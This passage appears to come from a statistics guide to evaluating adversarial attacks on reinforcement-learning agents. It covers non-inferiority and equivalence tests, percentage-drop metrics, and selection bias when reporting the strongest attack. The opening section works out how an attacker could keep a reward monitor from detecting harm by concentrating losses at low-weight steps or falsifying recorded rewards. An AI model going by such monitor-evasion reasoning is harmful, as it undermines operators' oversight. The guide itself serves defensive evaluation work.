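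### Whether an attacker could avoid detection

All of these changes were to the environment. Greenberg and Mannor didn't test an attacker trying to stay hidden, so the following is an inference from their formula.

An attacker who knew the weights could concentrate the harm in the steps with the smallest weights. In the two-step example, suppose the attack lowers reward by 5, only at the noisy second step. The weighted sum falls by 0.05, which is 0.05 standard deviations, while the plain sum falls by 0.5 standard deviations. With ten episodes, the weighted sum would detect the attack about 7% of the time, barely more than its false alarm rate, and the plain sum about 47% of the time. If the attacker could also raise reward by 0.05 at the first step, the weighted sum wouldn't change, although the agent would lose almost 2.5 units of reward per step. The pendulum with the longer pole produced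 a similar pattern by accident.

This would be harder in a real system. The attacker would need to estimate the weights, probably by recording many episodes. He would also need to control when the losses occur, which carryover makes difficult. Even a small loss at a heavily weighted step could reveal the attack.

The mixed test should be harder to evade because it includes the plain mean, which responds to a loss at any step. An attacker could still evade it by keeping the losses within normal variation over the longest period the tests cover. If the attacker could falsify the rewards that the monitor records, none of these tests would work, so the operator should measure reward through a channel the attacker can't reach.

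## What a significant or non-significant result means

If the engineer tests an attack and gets a p-value of 0.17, she can't conclude that the attack is harmless. Nor would a p-value of 0.005 show that it does serious damage. Each of the three claims she might want to make needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The drop is not zero | A confidence interval for the drop that excludes zero |
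| The drop is large enough to matter | A confidence interval that lies entirely above the smallest drop she cares about |
| The agent is robust | A drop too small to matter under every attack a realistic attacker could make, including those she hasn't tried |

A test of one attack can support the first two claims. It can disprove the third but never establish it.

### Testing against a margin

The margin is the smallest reward drop that would matter in practice, which depends on what the agent is for. If the operator would replace the controller's sensors only to avoid a loss of 5 or more, the margin is 5. The engineer has to set the margin before she sees the data, because afterwards she could always choose one just above the top of her confidence interval.

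Suppose ten agents have a mean return of 100 without an attack and the margin is 5. The table shows two experiments with the same measured drop of 3 but different standard errors.

| Standard error | 95% interval for the drop | p-value for "the drop is zero" | p-value for "the drop is 5 or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 to 7.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 to 4.8 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

In the first experiment, the drop is neither significantly different from zero nor shown to be below the margin. The true drop could be zero or it could be 7, so the engineer needs more data. In the second, the drop is significant but below the margin, so the attack does harm, but not enough to matter to this operator.

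The last column comes from a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a cheaper or safer drug is not much worse than the standard one. The null hypothesis is that the drop is at least as large as the margin, so a small p-value is evidence that the drop is smaller than the margin. The test statistic is the margin minus the observed drop, divided by the standard error. In the second experiment this is (5 − 3) / 0.8 = 2.5, and with 9 degrees of freedom the one-sided p-value is 0.017.

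To show that a drop in average reward is large enough to matter, a researcher could take "the drop is 5 or less" as the null hypothesis, where 5 is the chosen margin. If the observed drop were 8 with a standard error of 0.8, the 95% interval would be 6.2 to 9.8. The whole interval is above 5, so the researcher would reject the null.

An equivalence test checks whether the attack changes average reward by less than the margin in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a drop of 5 or more and one against a gain of 5 or more, and both have to be significant. A non-inferiority test is enough for an engineer who worries only about harm, but she needs an equivalence test to claim that the attack leaves reward essentially unchanged.

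Showing that a drop is small can take many more runs than detecting a large one. If ten pairs give a standard error of 2, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 6.3. With that standard deviation, the non-inferiority test would need about 12 pairs for 80% power at the 0.05 level if the true drop were zero, but more than 60 if it were 3, because 3 is closer to the margin of 5.

The effect size can't replace a margin. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of the paired differences is 2.5, so the drop of 3 has an effect size of 1.2, which most researchers would call large. The effect size is large because the agents all lost similar amounts, but they lost only 3% of their reward.

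Rare collapses can also go undetected when the mean is below the margin, because a small sample may not contain any. If even one collapse would be unacceptable, the engineer should set a separate limit on the collapse rate.

### Unchanged reward and higher safety cost

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) used a non-inferiority test for reward and a separate test for safety. The attack targets teams of agents trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In one task, six agents control two simulated robot hands that turn objects around, and the cost rises by 1 at every time step in which a particular finger bends too far.

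The attacker perturbs what one, two or three of the agents observe, and tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward so that an operator who monitors only reward notices nothing. The attack, MinMax, first searches for harmful actions that would work even if the other agents responded in the way that best limits the damage. It then searches for small changes to the observations that make the compromised agents take those actions. The MinMax-C version chooses actions by their predicted safety cost, and MinMax-R chooses them by their predicted reward.

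Zhu and colleagues compared each version with an older attack that uses the same prediction but doesn't plan for the other agents' response. They did this for four training algorithms and for one to three compromised agents, which makes 24 comparisons. In each, they calculated paired differences and ran two one-sided tests:

- The reward test asked whether reward under MinMax was at most 5% lower than under the older attack.
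- The cost test asked whether the safety cost under MinMax was higher.

For example, one experiment compared MinMax-C with an older attack on three agents in a team trained with the MAPPO-Lag algorithm. The mean reward was 3.1 higher under MinMax-C, with a 95% interval from 25.1 lower to 31.3 higher. A test of whether the difference was smaller than 31.2, which is 5% of 623.5, gave p = 0.014. The safety cost was 2.8 higher under MinMax-C, with an interval of 0.03 to 5.57 (p = 0.024).

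All 24 cost tests had p-values below 0.05, and all 24 reward tests had p-values of 0.05 or less. However, many of the confidence intervals are wide, and they and the p-values match what five pairs per comparison would give. Clinical trials usually require a one-sided p-value below 0.025 for non-inferiority, which is the same as requiring the whole 95% interval to lie within the margin. Nine of the 24 reward comparisons would fail that standard. In one of them, the interval included a loss of 39, while the margin was 27.5.

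These tests compare attacks with each other, so MinMax would still pass the reward test if it and the older attack both halved the team's reward. Zhu and colleagues report mean rewards for attacked and unattacked teams but do not test the difference. The table shows these means for MinMax-C with three compromised agents.

| Training algorithm | Reward, unattacked | Reward, attacked | Safety cost, unattacked | Safety cost, attacked |
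|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.8 |

The mean reward rose slightly in all four cases, while the safety cost rose by 19 to 64. This can happen because a safe team avoids some actions that would earn more reward, and the attack can make the team take them. A test on reward alone would not detect this harm, however many runs the experimenter did.

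For two of the algorithms, random noise on the same number of agents raised the safety cost almost as much as MinMax-C did. The cost reached 128.8 for MACPO and 46.9 for HASAC-Lag. But the noise also lowered their mean rewards, by 29 and 41 respectively. For those two teams, MinMax-C's main advantage over noise was that it kept the reward up.

The engineer can use the same design to compare attacked and unattacked runs. She would run each team on the same seeds with and without the attack, then test whether the reward drop is below the margin and whether the safety cost is higher under attack. She can claim that the attack does hidden harm only if both results are significant. She can run each test at the 0.05 level without correcting for multiple tests, because if the combined claim is false, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true, and she has at most a 5% chance of rejecting that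 one.

If a researcher sets her margin at 5% of the unattacked mean, the margin is uncertain because she estimates that mean from the same runs. She can account for this by subtracting 0.95 times the unattacked reward from the attacked reward in each pair, then testing whether the average difference is above zero.

An equivalence test is the right choice if the operator would investigate any unusual reward, high or low. For example, MinMax-R raised the mean reward of the HASAC-Lag team from 542.7 to 586.4 when it attacked three agents. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as stealthy as long as reward doesn't fall, but a monitor might well flag that 8% rise.

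### Percentage drops

A margin of 5% makes sense only if the unattacked mean is well above zero. The percentage drop is the reward drop divided by the unattacked mean, and it can give very different results for the same loss:

| Unattacked mean | Attacked mean | Reward drop | Percentage drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 150% |
| 0 | −3 | 3 | Undefined |
| −100 | −103 | 3 | −3% |

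In the last row, the harm looks like an improvement. The second row resembles the attack on automated stock traders, which reduced mean reward by 214%. That percentage is so large partly because the traders earned so little before the attack.

A mean near zero also makes the percentage drop imprecise. If the unattacked mean is 2 with a standard error of 1, the true mean could easily be 1 or 3, so a drop of 3 could be 300% or 100% of the true mean.

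In most tasks, the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, and the percentage drop depends on it. The average reward of the engineer's controllers fell from 0.90 to 0.79 per step, a drop of 12%. If she had added 1 to the reward at every step, the agents could have behaved the same way, but the drop would be 0.11 / 1.90, or 6%.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, try to avoid these problems with a different denominator. They attack agents that use a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Their normalised drop is

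(unattacked return − attacked return) / (|unattacked return| + 1).

The absolute value keeps harm positive when returns are negative, and the added 1 prevents division by zero. But the result depends on the units of reward. For the same runs of the engineer's controllers, the formula gives 0.11 / 1.90 = 0.06 with reward per step and 22 / 181 = 0.12 with the return over 200 steps. The added 1 has little effect when returns are in the hundreds, but it can dominate the result when they are below 1.

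The normalised drop can also exceed 1. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, so an attack that takes an agent from 20 to −21 has a normalised drop of 41 / 21 = 1.95. Guo and colleagues report 1.971 for Pong and 7.146 for another Atari game, PrivateEye. One type of attack on PrivateEye had a normalised drop of −3.286, which means the agent's return rose by more than three times the denominator. The unattacked return in PrivateEye is probably small compared with what the agent can gain or lose.

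PrivateEye contributes more than a quarter of the total drop across the 26 games. Without it, the average drop under WMAttack is 0.79 instead of 1.034. The paper's main conclusion still holds, because the two rival search methods average about 0.42 and 0.41 without that game, and WMAttack found the strongest attack in 24 of the 26 games. But 0.79 better describes its effect on a typical agent.

Dividing the drop by the difference between the unattacked agent's average reward and a random policy's gives a more stable measure. If the agent earns 100, a random policy earns 20 and the attack lowers reward by 3, the result is 3 / 80, or about 4%. Adding a constant to every reward or changing the units doesn't affect this ratio. It is still unreliable for an agent that barely beats the random policy, so the experimenter should always report both means and the drop in the original units.

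### Reporting the strongest of several attacks

Researchers often try several attacks and report the one with the largest drop. Suppose the engineer tries five attacks that all do nothing, and measures each drop with an independent standard error of 2. The largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.16 on average, so the largest measured drop will average about 1.16 × 2 = 2.3. With 21 attacks, it would average about 3.8.

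If a researcher compares five attacks with the same unattacked runs, the errors in the five estimated effects are correlated, because unattacked runs that happen to have unusually high rewards make every attack look more harmful. At a correlation of 0.5, the average exaggeration falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

A researcher who picks the strongest-looking of five attacks can avoid bias from that choice by picking the attack on one set of seeds and testing it on another. The luck that made an attack look strongest on the first set doesn't carry over, so the measured drop on the second set is right on average and she can use an ordinary paired t-test. But she may pick the wrong attack. If one attack lowered reward by 4 and the other four did nothing, she would pick the right one about 79% of the time. She could instead test all five attacks on all her runs and correct for multiple tests.

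As with any test, the new seeds have to match the claim, so testing a claim about agents trained this way requires training new agents, not just running new episodes.

The automated search in WMAttack selects from many options, which include the type of attack, the size of the perturbation, the number of optimisation steps and the random seed. If two configurations differ only in their seeds, the search may pick the luckier one. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by running short trials, then re-evaluating the most promising attacks over more episodes.

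Their results suggest that luck played some part in the short trials. They compared versions of the method with and without its main components, and in every version the average drop was smaller at the end of the search than after the first round. For the full method, it shrank from 0.770 to 0.665. A search for stronger attacks should make the drop larger. They don't explain why it shrank, but we would expect this if the attacks that did best in the first round were partly lucky.

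### The minimum over several restarts

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* uses one set of seeds to train its agents, a second to choose which saved version of the policy to release, and a third to report results, so the choice of policy can't inflate the reported success rates.

The paper reports the lowest success rate across 21 attack settings, with 30 episodes in each. For the undefended policy, success fell from 95.8% without an attack to 2.5% in the worst setting. That fall is far too large to be explained by picking the lowest of 21 results, but picking the lowest could matter more when comparing two defences with similar results.

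The paper also examines whether its attacks were too weak. One of them, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random perturbation and improves it in ten small steps, so the attack's strength can depend on the starting point. Repeating the attack from five random starting points and taking the minimum success rate lowered the success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with a single start.

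Taking such a minimum is a legitimate attack if a real attacker could make the same choice. For example, before each action, an attacker with a copy of the victim's network could try five starting points and use the perturbation most likely to change the action. Each episode would then have only one outcome, so nobody would select among outcomes afterwards.

An attacker could also rehearse the whole episode five times and use the most damaging version of the attack. That requires a simulator that reproduces the episode exactly, including the map and any random events. Without one, the attacker can't know which version will do the most damage.

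If the experimenter runs five full sets of 30 episodes and reports the lowest average, much of the extra harm may be noise. Each set contains 120 agents, four per episode. If each agent independently had an 80% chance of reaching its goal, the standard error of a set's success rate would be 3.7 percentage points. The lowest of five sets would then be about 4 points too low on average, even if all five starting points were equally good. That is within the 3 to 8 points that the paper found. Using the same maps in every set would reduce the exaggeration, while agents blocking one another would increase it.

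Running the strongest starting point again on new episodes would show whether its advantage is real.

Taking the minimum over restarts doesn't undermine the paper's main result. With the larger of two perturbation sizes, the undefended policy succeeded 42.5% of the time and the better of the two defended policies 75.8%, a gap too wide for taking the minimum to produce. With the smaller perturbation, the two defended policies succeeded 79.2% and 82.5% of the time, which is too close to rank them with confidence.

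### When an attack finds no drop

The opposite mistake is to test a weak attack, find no drop and call the agent robust. In one of the tasks Guo and colleagues used, an agent swings a ball into a cup. A random search over attack settings found a normalised drop of only 0.049, while WMAttack found a drop of 0.865 against the same agent. The larger drop came from the best version of a type of attack called FAB. The best version of another type, Square Attack, reached only 0.115, so an experimenter who tried only Square Attack could have concluded that the agent was fairly robust.

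A drop of zero can also mean that the agent was already earning the minimum reward without an attack. In the Atari game Freeway and a pendulum swing-up task, Guo and colleagues report a drop of exactly 0.000 for every type of attack, although the strongest attacks changed about half of the agents' actions. Rewards in these tasks can't go below zero, so the agents were probably earning nothing even without an attack. Before interpreting a small drop, the experimenter should check that the agent's reward without an attack is well above the minimum.

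If an attack lowers reward significantly, any attacker able to carry it out can do at least that much harm. Even if a non-inferiority test shows that one attack lowers reward by less than the margin, a stronger attack could still lower it by more.

Testing only the largest perturbation an attacker could make isn't enough, because a larger perturbation doesn't always do more harm. In some of the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the MinMax attack was most effective with medium-sized perturbations. An attack algorithm searches imperfectly, so it can miss a harmful small perturbation when it has a wider range to search.

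To make a good case for robustness, the experimenter should try several types of attack at several strengths, tune each one to the agent, and show on new seeds that every drop is below the margin. Because all the tests have to succeed, she doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. Even then, her evidence covers only the attacks she tried. The path-finding paper acknowledges this limit and doesn't claim that its lowest success rates are the true worst case.

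Only a mathematical proof can cover every perturbation up to a given size, and the proof has to be about the quantity of interest. The path-finding paper calculates such a guarantee with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an observation many times and takes the action the policy chooses most often. One can then prove, with high confidence, that no perturbation below a certain size will change that action.

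The policy with the largest average guaranteed size succeeded only 57.5% of the time without an attack and 0.8% of the time in the worst attacked setting. The guarantee applied to the smoothed version of the policy, not to the version tested under attack. It also covered only whether the action would change, so a policy that consistently chose bad actions could still have a large guaranteed size.
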